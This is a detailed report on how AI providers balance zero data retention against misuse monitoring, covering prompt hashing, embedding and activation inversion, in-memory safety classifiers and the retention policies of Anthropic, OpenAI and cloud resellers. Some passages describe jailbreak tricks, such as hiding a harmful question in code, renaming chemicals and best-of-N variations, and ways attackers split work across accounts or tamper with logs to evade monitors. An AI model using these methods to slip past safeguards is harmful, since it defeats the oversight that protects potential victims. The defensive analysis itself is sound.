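An attacker's list of guesses will not include a long, unusual prompt, but business software often builds prompts from templates. If a hospital's software sends "Summarise the record of patient 48210977" and the attacker knows the template, only the eight digits are unknown. The attacker can try all 100 million possibilities in a tenth of a second.

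Hashing identifiers has the same weakness. The older, still common type of network address (IPv4) has about 4.3 billion possible values, so an attacker can test them all in just over four seconds. In a 16-digit payment card number, the first six digits identify the issuer and the last is a check digit computed from the others. That leaves nine unknown digits, or a billion possibilities, for each issuer.

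How well a hash protects text depends on how hard the text is to guess. *PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) proposes an assistant for shared screens whose audit log keeps hashes of sensitive text instead of the text itself. Its example is an API key, a long random password for software, which nobody could guess. Hashing would protect the support ticket number on the same screen much less, because a ticket number is easier to guess.

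A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the computation. Identical prompts still produce identical values, so the provider can find repeats. But a thief who takes the log without the key can't test guesses at the prompts, and a typical 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, far too many to try.

Anyone who holds the key, including the provider, can still test guesses as quickly as before, and a court could presumably order the provider to check a list of prompts. The provider can slow guessing by keeping the key in a separate device that computes only a limited number of hashes a second. The provider's 10 million requests a day average 116 a second, so a limit of 1,000 a second would leave room for busy periods. At that limit, testing a billion guesses would take more than 11 days.

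The provider can also replace the key every month and destroy the old one. After that, nobody can test guesses against the older hashes, but the provider can't match prompts across months either. Giving each customer a separate key limits the damage if one key leaks, but the provider can't see when somebody is sending the same prompt through many customers. A commitment uses a new random value for every record, so it hides even exact repeats. It is useful for proving what a record contained, but not for detecting misuse.

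Similarity-preserving hashes give similar values to similar texts, whereas plain hashes of slightly different texts look unrelated. One common method, MinHash, splits the prompt into short overlapping runs of words and stores perhaps 128 numbers computed from them. If two prompts share 90% of their word runs, about 115 of the 128 numbers will match. This would help detect the pattern Anthropic described, in which variations of one innocent-looking prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts.

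Storing a separate numeric fingerprint for each short run of words makes a prompt easier to guess, because an attacker can guess a few words at a time instead of all of it at once. Adding a secret key prevents this, but anyone with the log can still see which requests resemble each other. If they know the text of one, they can infer much of the text of the similar ones.

### Embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred or more, that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. With stored embeddings, a provider could search for paraphrases of a known harmful request that share few of its words. It could also later look for a kind of misuse that nobody had anticipated when the requests arrived.

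An attacker can turn an embedding back into text, which many people have assumed was impossible. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that uses two models. The first guesses a text from its embedding. The attacker then computes the embedding of the guess, and the second model uses the difference between that and the real embedding to correct the guess. With 50 rounds of correction and several candidates kept in each round, the method recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly from the embeddings of an open model.

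The method did worse on longer texts. With an OpenAI embedding model, it recovered 61% of passages of about 32 tokens but only 8% of those averaging 81. However, an attacker may not need every word. From embeddings of short extracts from clinical notes, with invented patient names, the method reproduced only 26% of the extracts exactly but recovered 89% of full names. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), a reproduction, reached 94% in the strongest setting. In a weaker setting with OpenAI embeddings, it got 3.4%, compared with the 14.8% Morris and colleagues had reported.

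Text can also be recovered from newer commercial embeddings. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested texts of 60 to 80 characters with at most five rounds of correction. The attack recovered 47.4% of health questions, 24.5% of general instructions and 9.8% of code snippets from the embeddings of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, ignoring differences in capitalization and leading or trailing spaces. The high figure for health may partly reflect stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", and the questions were not patient records. Training the attack took about 61 hours on five graphics cards, which many thieves could afford. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes a newer method, Zero2Text, that needs no training, only the ability to query the embedding model.

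Embeddings can reveal content even when the embedding model is secret. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, learned to translate embeddings from an unknown model into those of a known one without any matching pairs of texts, then ran an existing attack on the translations. For some pairs of models, the attack revealed information about as many as 80% of emails, including names of people and companies, although the test used only 50 emails and a language model judged the results. The translation worked almost as well with 50,000 embeddings as with a million. A provider with 10 million requests a day would produce that many in about seven minutes.

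Adding random noise to the embeddings helps against simple attacks. Morris and colleagues found a level of noise that cut the quality of the recovered text to 13% of its original score while making searches only about 2% less accurate. But *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attack that first trains a network to remove the noise. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, in which an attack recovered no meaningful words from noisy embeddings that each covered four tokens. Still, the failure of one kind of attack is a weak reason to keep such data for years.

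An attacker probably couldn't recover a 1,500-token prompt word for word from one embedding, but might recover its subject and some names. However, search systems often split long texts into short chunks and compute an embedding for each, and these attacks work best on short texts. Embeddings don't save much space either. OpenAI's has 1,536 numbers, which take up about 6 kilobytes at four bytes each, while the average request and response together contain 8 kilobytes of text. Elaasar and Lopes recommend limiting access to embeddings, and how long they are kept, as strictly as for the original text. A provider that does this gains little privacy by deleting the text.

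### Model activations

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes for each token, such as the key-value tensors that providers cache. Small classifiers called probes can check activations for signs of misuse, so a provider might want to store them and run better probes later.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a language model's activations almost certainly determine its input. The proof covers the usual design, in which the model reads from left to right, and relies on activations varying very smoothly with the model's parameters. This smoothness means that two different prompts give identical final activations either at every parameter setting or only on a set of settings with zero volume. The researchers ruled out the first possibility by constructing a setting where the activations differ. A randomly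 initialised model has zero probability of landing in the zero-volume set, and they showed that ordinary training doesn't move it there. They also compared about five billion pairs of prompts on real models and found no pair with the same final activation.

They then built a method to recover the text from the activations. An activation depends only on the current token and the ones before it, so an attacker can try candidates for the first token until the activation matches, then move on to the second. The method recovered all 100 20-token test prompts exactly on GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, in 28 seconds on average. It took about nine minutes for ten-token prompts on a compressed version of the larger Llama-3.1-8B, again without errors.

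The attacker needs a copy of the model and one layer's activations for every token. In principle, the final activation also determines the whole prompt, but the researchers left finding an efficient way to recover the prompt from it to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which studies recovery from every token's activations, also treats efficient computation as the remaining difficulty. Longer prompts are not safe either, as *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) reports recovering prompts of up to 4,112 tokens.

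Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that anyone who stores activations is "effectively handling the user's verbatim text". They name a leaked key-value cache as one way an attacker might get activations, so the caches that OpenAI and Google keep for up to 24 hours should get the same protection as prompts.

Activations also take up far more space than the text. If a model computes 4,096 two-byte numbers per token at each layer, the activations from a single layer for a request and response totaling 2,000 tokens fill about 16 megabytes, roughly 2,000 times as much as the text. It makes more sense to run the probe while the model is running and save only the probe's result.

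### A ranking and a minimum set

The table lists fields from most to least worth keeping. The ratings are judgements, based on each field being stored in the form given in the last column.

| Field | Usefulness | Leakage | Mainly helps to find | How to store it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account and end-user pseudonym | High | Medium | Repeated misuse by one person | As they are, with names held elsewhere |
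| Risk score and category | High | Medium | Requests that look harmful | Top category, score band, classifier version |
| Time | High | Low | Accounts acting in step | To the minute |
| Payment identifier | High | Medium | Linked fake accounts | Keyed hash |
| Network address | Medium | Medium | Linked fake accounts | Keyed hash; full address for 30 days |
| Tools called | Medium | Low | Unusual agent activity | Kind of tool and number of calls |
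| Token counts | Medium | Low | Bulk extraction | Rounded totals |
| Keyed hash of the prompt | Medium | Low without the key | Exact repeats | Key in a separate, rate-limited device |
| Similarity-preserving hash | High | Medium | Variations on one prompt | With a key, for 30 days |
| Plain hash of the prompt | Medium | High for guessable text | Exact repeats | Replace with a keyed hash |
| Embedding | High | High | Paraphrases of harmful requests | Compare with known cases, then delete |
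| Activations | High | Nearly total | Signs that a probe can detect | Run the probe, then delete |

The first eight rows are a defensible minimum. Each has a specific purpose, which the GDPR requires for storing personal data, and none lets a thief reconstruct the prompt. The similarity-preserving hash is worth adding if the provider has seen coordinated campaigns. The keyed hash should cover only the user's latest message, because including earlier conversation and attached files would make almost every hash unique.

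Under this scheme, the system administrator's request for a takeover script would leave an entry with the date and time, 3 December, 14:02; account 4471; a user pseudonym; hashes of the payment method and network address; the model's name; 1,500 tokens in and 500 out; one call to a code tool; the classifier's label (cyber misuse, band three of four) and version; and a keyed hash of the message. Such an entry might take up 300 bytes, so a day's log of all 10 million requests would come to about 3 gigabytes, compared with 80 gigabytes for the text.

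## Screening each request before it is deleted

The log entry for the administrator's request includes the label "cyber misuse, band three of four". Once the provider has deleted the text, nobody can check whether that label was right. Oversight under ZDR therefore depends heavily on the classifier labelling each request accurately while the text is still in memory.

### How in-memory screening works

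*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, describes one such system in detail. It uses two stages to classify requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage is a probe on the model's activations. For each token, the probe multiplies the activations from every layer by learned weights and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange looks so far. A running average of these scores prevents a single odd token from triggering a flag, and the system has to store only one number between tokens.

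The probe needs almost no extra computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

If the average passes a threshold, a separate language model examines the prompt and the response so far. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the second model's, and a high enough score stops the response. Anthropic tried the system in December 2025 as a "shadow deployment", which normally means scoring live traffic without acting on the scores. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second model, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries.

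The second stage checks the prompt and response together because attackers had found ways to make each look harmless alone. In one attack, the user scattered the words of a harmful question through computer code and asked the model to reassemble them. In another, the user told the model to refer to dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings". Checking prompts and responses together roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses.

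Screening each request before it is deleted doesn't require storing any text, but it checks each exchange separately, so it can miss misuse that is visible only across many requests.

### What a provider can do with a flag

The mildest action OpenAI may take is to delay a streamed response while it runs more checks, then either start the stream or stop the request. It may also return an error partway through a response, after the user has seen the beginning.

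A provider can also send a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a classifier flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers instead. A student whose harmless question is flagged by mistake still gets an answer, so the mistake does less damage than it would if the request were refused.

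More severe actions affect the user's later requests too. When OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the identifier that the customer's software sends for that end user, and says it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". An organisation that repeatedly reaches high risk levels gets a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, the organisation loses access to the model.

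OpenAI applies extra blocks to individual requests from ZDR customers, presumably because staff can't read the requests later. These customers may get an error when a request looks "potentially suspicious", so a hospital with ZDR may have more harmless requests refused than a customer that allows storage.

### How AI companies and cloud resellers handle the text

Many businesses buy access to models through a cloud company, which has its own rules. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* covers Amazon's service for using other companies' models, and Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* covers Google's models and the ones it resells. The table leaves out the exceptions for suspected child sexual abuse images.

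| Service | Text kept after screening | Who may read flagged text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, with ZDR | None | Nobody at OpenAI |
| Anthropic, with ZDR | Flagged sessions, up to 2 years | Anthropic |
| Microsoft, with modified abuse monitoring | None | Nobody at Microsoft |
| Amazon Bedrock, most OpenAI models | Flagged text, up to 30 days, unless AWS grants full ZDR | Automated systems |
| Amazon Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Everything, up to 30 days, with a temporary exemption for some customers | AWS reviewers |
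| Google Cloud, most Google models | Suspicious prompts, up to 90 days, except for customers with a master agreement | Authorised Google employees |
| Google Cloud, Claude Fable and recent GPT models | Everything, up to 30 days, unless the model's maker approves ZDR | Authorised Google employees |

The same model can come with different privacy terms depending on who sells it. By default, AWS stores only flagged text from OpenAI's recent models, while Google stores all of it. AWS stores text from Claude Fable 5 without sharing it, but Google requires customers to agree to share it with Anthropic. Customers should therefore check the reseller's terms as well as the model company's.

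The label "zero data retention" (ZDR) can mislead too. For one model, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), Google Cloud may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days inside the customer's own cloud environment. Google calls this "ZDR-aligned" for customers with a master agreement, because it has no right to have people review those customers' logs. But the text is still stored, and the customer's own encryption keys don't protect it.

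Microsoft lets only certain customers turn off storage and human review, mainly those its account teams manage. Its automated systems may still check these customers' prompts and responses as they pass through. If these systems detect severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access or ask it to turn human review back on.

### How many flags are real

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the hypothetical provider gets about 10,000 false flags a day, as calculated earlier. If its classifier catches 95% of the day's 100 harmful requests, fewer than 1% of the flags are correct, even though the classifier labels about 99.9% of all requests correctly.

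Suppose the provider runs a second, more careful check on the flagged requests before deleting them, and this check keeps 90% of the true flags but only 1% of the false ones.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the first check | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Still flagged after the second | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |

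The second check misses about nine more harmful requests, but nearly half the remaining flags are correct. With the first check alone, refusing 10,000 harmless requests a day to stop 95 harmful ones may be acceptable for weapons questions, but suspending 10,000 innocent users is not. Even with both checks, suspending users after a single flag would cut off about 100 innocent people a day.

The assumption that a second check can remove 99% of false flags roughly matches Anthropic's results, since the whole system flagged fewer than one in a hundred of the queries that the probe passed on. But the probe passed on 5.5% of traffic, which presumably included many requests that were easy to clear. In the worked example, the second check starts with only 0.1% of requests, the harmless ones that look most like misuse. It leaves 186 flags a day, or 0.002% of requests. At Anthropic's rate of 0.05%,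 the provider would get 5,000 flags a day, of which at most 100 could be real.

The second check also has to make different mistakes from the first. If both flag vaccine research as weapons research, the second won't correct the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a language-model classifier were less closely related than those of two language-model classifiers, which suggests that a provider should combine different kinds of checks.

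Flag rates vary widely with where a company sets its threshold. The first version of Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions switched to a weaker model, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026). The company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch. In August 2026, it retrained the biology classifier on rewritten rules, which reduced switches on biology requests by about 85% in its tests.

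The 95% detection rate is harder to compare with published figures, because nobody knows how much real misuse a classifier misses. Cunningham and colleagues tested their best probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get weapons information, and about 1.4% of the attempts succeeded. That low rate is encouraging, but an attempt can also fail because the model's answer is useless, so the probe did not necessarily catch the other 98.6%. Attackers will also invent methods that the testers did not think of.

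### What is lost when nobody can read a flagged request

If the text were stored, one reviewer could check the 186 flags in about three hours, at a minute each. Some decisions would be easy, such as dismissing a chemistry homework question. The administrator's request would take longer, because the text doesn't show who owns the server. Reviewing all the flags from the first check alone would take about 21 people working eight-hour days. Under ZDR, adding reviewers wouldn't help, because the text they would need to read isn't kept.

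Deleting prompts also makes appeals harder to judge. OpenAI asks customers who contest repeated blocks to send the exact error message, the time, the request number and "a brief, redacted description of the task". Staff then have to compare the customer's own description with a classifier score that may be wrong. If the customer has kept the prompt and will share it, the provider can run the classifier again. It can also compare the prompt's keyed hash with the one in the log to confirm that the customer hasn't substituted a more innocent one.

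A provider also loses its main way of finding misuse that the classifier missed. If the text were kept, reviewers could read requests that scored just below the threshold, where missed cases are more likely. A random sample would turn up few, since the two checks miss only about 14 harmful requests a day, or one in every 700,000 requests. Under ZDR, reviewers can count the requests that scored just below the threshold but can't read them.

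Perhaps the greatest loss is that the provider can't re-scan old traffic when its classifier improves. Fourteen missed requests a day are more than 400 a month. If a better classifier caught half of them, a provider with 30 days of text could find over 200 harmful requests that it had already answered. When Anthropic's testers discovered the trick of hiding a question in computer code, a provider with stored text could have looked for earlier users of it, whereas a provider under ZDR can detect the trick only from the day it updates its classifier. The similarity-preserving hashes described earlier would help a little, but only if attackers had reused much the same wording.

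Re-scanning can also clear people who were flagged by mistake. Questions about lab results that triggered Fable 5's biology classifier in June might not trigger it after the August update. If the provider has kept the old scores but not the questions, it can't tell which of the June flags were mistakes. It should at least give less weight to flags from classifier versions it knows were too broad.

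According to Forrester, Anthropic says it requires 30-day retention on its most capable models partly to reduce false positives and catch new attacks.

### Partial substitutes for reading the text

A provider can estimate its classifier's false-positive rate without reading any requests. When 99% of flags are false, the share of requests flagged is close to the share wrongly flagged. The provider can also run a new classifier alongside the old one on live traffic and count how often they disagree, as long as both finish before the text is deleted. The counts show whether the new classifier flags fewer requests, but not whether the ones it lets through are harmless.

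The provider can estimate the classifier's detection rate by sending invented harmful requests through the live system. If the classifier flags 950 out of 1,000, its detection rate for requests of that kind is about 95%, give or take 1.4 percentage points. The estimate covers only the kinds of misuse that somebody thought to include.

Public data can help set thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues adjusted two earlier systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the two systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of queries. The public data gave the right order of magnitude, but for the second system it gave more than double the actual rate. For the hypothetical provider, the difference between 0.1% and 0.038% is about 6,000 refusals a day.

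Many customers allow storage, and reviewers can read their flagged requests to find out what the classifier gets wrong. The results may not apply to ZDR customers, who include hospitals and banks with unusual traffic. A biology classifier that rarely flags a software company's requests could often flag a hospital's routine questions. The provider could ask a few hospitals to share a small sample with the names removed, which would be more useful than a much larger sample from software companies.

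Customers can also review their own flags. OpenAI lets ZDR customers investigate alerts using their own records and then choose whether to share anything with OpenAI. If the hypothetical provider has 5,000 customers, 186 flags a day is about one per customer every 27 days, which most could manage. With only the first check, each customer would get about two flags a day, nearly all of them false, and many would probably stop reviewing them.

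A customer can give the provider much of the information it needs to improve the classifier, without sending any text, by reporting only whether each flag was real or mistaken. But customers have reasons to answer "mistaken", since a real case could embarrass them or make them lose access. Customer review works best against a rogue employee or a stolen password, and fails completely when the customer itself is misusing the model.

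### Matching known illegal images

A provider can detect known images of child sexual abuse without having to judge what they mean. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assess such images. The charity gives member companies a list of hashes of the known images, as AWS explains in a guide for its customers. A company computes the hash of each uploaded image while the image is in memory and compares the hash with the list. If there is no match, the company can delete the image as usual.

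An ordinary hash would miss an image that someone had resized or saved again. Companies therefore often use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when an image changes slightly. These can occasionally match an unrelated picture, so someone has to check the matches. Amazon, for example, has human reviewers do this for its photo storage service.

AI services often add classifiers to catch newly made images. AWS screens the images that customers send to Bedrock and those that models produce, and may store flagged images for review. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a check that covers only images in requests.

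Hash lists are much less useful for text. People who share abuse images often pass around the same files, but a model writes a new answer almost every time, and a user can ask for the same thing in thousands of ways. Perceptual hashing can't solve this, because two prompts can share most of their words and ask for different things, or share almost none and ask for the same thing. A list can still catch a harmful prompt that people copy unchanged from a website.

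Whether text is legitimate also often depends on how it is used, which a list can't record. An image of child abuse is illegal whoever sends it, but running the administrator's script is legitimate on the firm's own server and a crime on someone else's.

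## Detecting misuse spread over many sessions and accounts

A person's earlier requests can help show why they are making a new one. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example in August 2026, which Axios published. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then asks in a later conversation about remote access or what security tools can detect. An administrator protecting a server could ask either question, but together they might mean that someone is preparing an attack.

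Chat software usually sends the conversation so far with each new message, so a classifier that checks one request at a time can still read all of it. But it can miss misuse that is split between conversations, accounts, or agents that each receive only part of a task. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's September threat report. An agent in an operation against roughly 50 organisations handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen login credentials from one session to the next.

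A monitor has to keep some information about one conversation to connect it with a later one, as Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). Gogia thinks providers disagree about how much of the original text they need in addition to the signals they compute from it. Anthropic's position in June 2026 was that it needed all of the text for 30 days.

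### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model: Claude Mythos 5, for approved partners only, and Claude Fable 5, for general use with extra safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Since then, Anthropic has required by default that prompts and responses from both be stored for 30 days, on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models under this rule. By November, they also included versions 5.1 and 5.2 of each.

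The rule overrode existing zero data retention (ZDR) agreements. A hospital with ZDR could use Fable 5 only by switching on retention for a workspace, a separately managed part of its account. Its other workspaces kept ZDR but could use only older models. Customers who bought access through Microsoft's cloud had to create a separate subscription.

Anthropic says it needs the text of prompts and responses to catch attacks that no single request reveals. These include state espionage, data extortion and "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Anthropic also says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that some of the misuse it had seen involved credentials stolen from business customers, and that stolen credentials are hard to detect without watching traffic for abnormal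 behaviour.

Detecting these kinds of misuse requires different amounts of stored text. The similarity-preserving hashes described earlier and a count of refusals could probably catch hundreds of variations of one prompt without any stored text. Use of stolen credentials may show up in metadata, as requests from a new network address at odd hours. Espionage is a stronger reason to keep text, because the requests in a long operation can cover different subjects, come from different accounts, and may be linked only by a target's name.

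Anthropic gives no figures in these documents for how much the stored text improves detection. It could measure this by running a single-request classifier and a 30-day monitor on the same traffic and counting the attacks that only the monitor finds. It also doesn't justify the choice of 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic says it needs data for "a meaningful period of time" without arguing that this means 30 days.

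Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning benchmark, also declined to run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions. Many companies would have had to notify all their customers and change contracts to let Anthropic hold their data. Others objected to the reviewers because strict rules govern who may see privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports, and these companies already had staff with the training and clearance to read them.

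Anthropic also weakened its promises about human review, though it may not have changed what its reviewers do. In June, its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* promised that employees could open conversations only after a flag for "potential serious harm" or at the customer's written request. The later version gives a flag for "potential harm" as one example of when a review can happen, and omits an earlier statement that reviewers' tools prevent copying and export.

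In an August risk report, which Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule. It also saw a real risk to its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar rule, but considered retention "essential" against attacks that span many requests. The following week, OpenAI announced that it would not do so.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

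On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding patterns across related requests while keeping zero data retention (ZDR). The customer stores the prompts and responses on infrastructure it controls, and OpenAI's automated systems analyse them. When these systems identify a risk, OpenAI receives only a category and a severity level, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer receives the full alert and investigates it using its own records. It can choose to share text with OpenAI, for instance to appeal.

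This arrangement still requires somebody to keep the text, so a hospital that wants no copy to exist can't have this kind of monitoring. A hospital that does keep a copy has to search it when a patient asks for erasure, and may have to produce it in a lawsuit. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* adds that neither company has addressed whether a plaintiff suing it could obtain logs from a customer's servers.

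OpenAI is also developing an option to store the text itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's software must still read the text to analyse it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* distinguishes the claim "our employees can't see it" from "our systems can't see it". With the key services that cloud companies sell, a customer typically keeps the main key inside the service and gives a particular program permission to request decryption. The service logs each request, and the customer can withdraw the permission. While the program is working, however, its machine holds readable text in memory.

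A provider could make the stronger claim more believable by running the monitor on hardware that hides the text even from the machine's operator. In the talk abstract *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali proposes this approach and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among its challenges. Tetali leads OpenAI's work on privacy-preserving infrastructure, but OpenAI didn't say in August whether Private Safety Processing would use such hardware.

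OpenAI planned to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. As of early December, it appears to have publicly announced neither, so anyone who isn't an early tester has only the August description to rely on. The early testers include Microsoft and the data company Databricks, according to a Bloomberg report that The Next Web cites.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

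Anthropic had been planning something similar. The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data* reports that Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, posted on 20 August that the company was working with more than 100 customers on a system that would keep their data in "infrastructure you own and control". Anthropic announced the system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), with Fable 5.1 on 1 September. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes the change as a retreat after pushback from businesses.

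Under EFS, a customer can store its prompts and responses in its own cloud account. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. They send any alerts to the customer's own staff for review. In a customer statement from Anthropic's announcement, reproduced by Help Net Security, Wells Fargo security chief Munish Kumar Sharma said the bank keeps custody of its data "while Anthropic operates the detection".

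Anthropic offers customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as three separate options, so a customer who wants what Wells Fargo describes has to check that it has enabled all three. Moving the text into its own account wouldn't by itself rule out review by Anthropic's staff.

Anthropic hasn't said how long the rolling window is. The Stack expected in August that a 30-day requirement would remain, but wrote in September that customers would store the data under their own retention policies. The length matters because attackers can slow down. If someone spreads 300 requests evenly over 90 days, a 30-day window contains only about 100 of them at any time.

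Until EFS was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use the Fable models with ZDR. The arrangement covers only a customer's own internal business applications. A hospital could use Fable for its doctors, but a software firm that sells a help-desk assistant to other companies would need separate terms. Anthropic can withdraw it, and its real-time classifiers still check every request.

The interim arrangement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's argument. In August, the company considered stored text essential for detecting sophisticated attacks, but weeks later it agreed to go without it for some of its largest customers. Perhaps it judged that banks and hospitals it had vetted were unlikely to launch such attacks, although someone else could still do so with their stolen credentials. The commercial cost of the rule probably mattered too.

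EFS became available in late November, in what Pogorelec describes as a public beta for eligible organisations. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Each alert is a "Safety Case", a report without prompts or responses that a security team can load into its existing threat-tracking software. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the monitor and the data stays in that company's environment. EFS is not yet available to customers of Microsoft's Foundry service.

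Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but customers pay their cloud company to store and move the data. If the hypothetical provider's 10 million daily requests come from 5,000 customers, the average customer sends 2,000 a day. Thirty days of these requests and their responses take up about 480 megabytes, which costs very little to store. Paying people to investigate the alerts would cost far more.

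### The three designs compared

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is stored | With Anthropic or the cloud company | On the customer's infrastructure; an option to use OpenAI's is in development | In the customer's cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or the cloud company; eligible customers can use their own | The customer | The customer, if it chooses this option |
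| What software reads the text | Automated safety systems | OpenAI's automated systems | A monitor run by Anthropic, Amazon or Google |
| Who receives flags | The provider's safety team | The customer, in full; OpenAI, in brief | The customer |
| What the provider learns | Potentially the full flagged text | Category and severity | Not specified for these alerts |
| Which people may look at the text | Approved reviewers | The customer's staff; OpenAI's if the customer shares it | The customer's staff |
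| Status in early December 2026 | In force by default | In testing, as far as is publicly known | Public beta |

OpenAI's exception for images of suspected child sexual abuse applies to its system too.

Anthropic says that alerts under EFS go directly to customers and that its employees don't need to review them, but it doesn't say whether its own systems also receive a category or severity level. If they don't, Anthropic can't suspend an account because of a pattern that only this monitor has found. OpenAI explicitly keeps that ability.

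### ZDR and the most permissive models

Providers offer some models with fewer restrictions to approved users, such as security researchers who need to test real attacks. Because these models refuse fewer requests, providers have more reason to monitor how people use them. These models are therefore the most likely exceptions to zero data retention (ZDR).

Anthropic's terms fit this expectation. The interim ZDR arrangement lists Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 but no Mythos models. Approved partners using Mythos for security work therefore can't have ZDR under the published terms, although Bonifacic's report suggests that they may now be able to store the text themselves. Google Cloud's logging of prompts to Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), described earlier, is a similar exception. OpenAI made no exception for permissive models in its August announcement, but it can withdraw ZDR from individual customers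 for specific models, so it could make such exceptions case by case.

### When the customer is the wrongdoer

Suppose the software firm with the help-desk assistant is a front for a gang that breaks into other companies. Under the 30-day rule, a reviewer could read the flagged conversations and Anthropic could close the account. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI would have only a category and a severity level, but could still act on them. The gang would get the full alert and might learn which of its activities triggered it.

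Under EFS, the alert would go to the gang and possibly to nobody else. Anthropic would still have its single-request classifiers, but the gang would presumably have split its work into small pieces to avoid them.

A customer that controls the storage could also delete or rewrite conversations before the monitor reads them. A provider can guard against this by keeping a hash of each conversation and checking that the stored text still matches. It can also suspend access to the model whenever the monitor can't read the store. Neither company has published enough detail to show whether it takes either precaution.

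Both companies limit these systems to eligible customers, which helps because a large bank is much less likely to be a front for criminals than an account opened yesterday with a prepaid card. But the argument for leaving alerts with the customer depends on that vetting, so it gets weaker as a provider extends the system to smaller and less familiar companies.

### When somebody steals the customer's credentials

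Customer-held text works much better for detecting stolen keys, because the customer wants to catch the thief. If someone steals a key from a hospital's billing department and uses it to ask about attacking other organisations, a monitor can flag that the requests no longer resemble billing work. The hospital's staff can then check whether anyone there sent them, whereas a reviewer at Anthropic reading the same text would have to ask the hospital.

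Responses to alerts can be slow because, as Help Net Security notes, the customer now has to staff the alert queue. A large bank has people on duty early on a Sunday morning, but a small clinic may not open the alert until Monday. If the provider received even the alert's severity level, it could suspend the stolen key at once and wait for the clinic to respond.

The stored text also gives thieves a new target. An average customer of the hypothetical provider would hold about 60,000 requests and their responses. A thief whose access extends to the customer's cloud account could read all of them and perhaps delete the alerts. The customer should therefore use separate credentials for the store and send alerts to a system that cannot be controlled with either set.

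### When the activity spans several customers

An attacker who has stolen keys from 20 companies can split the work evenly among those keys. If the provider stores everyone's text, its monitor can search all of it for requests about the same target. If each company holds its own text, a monitor that examines one store at a time finds only a twentieth of the operation in each.

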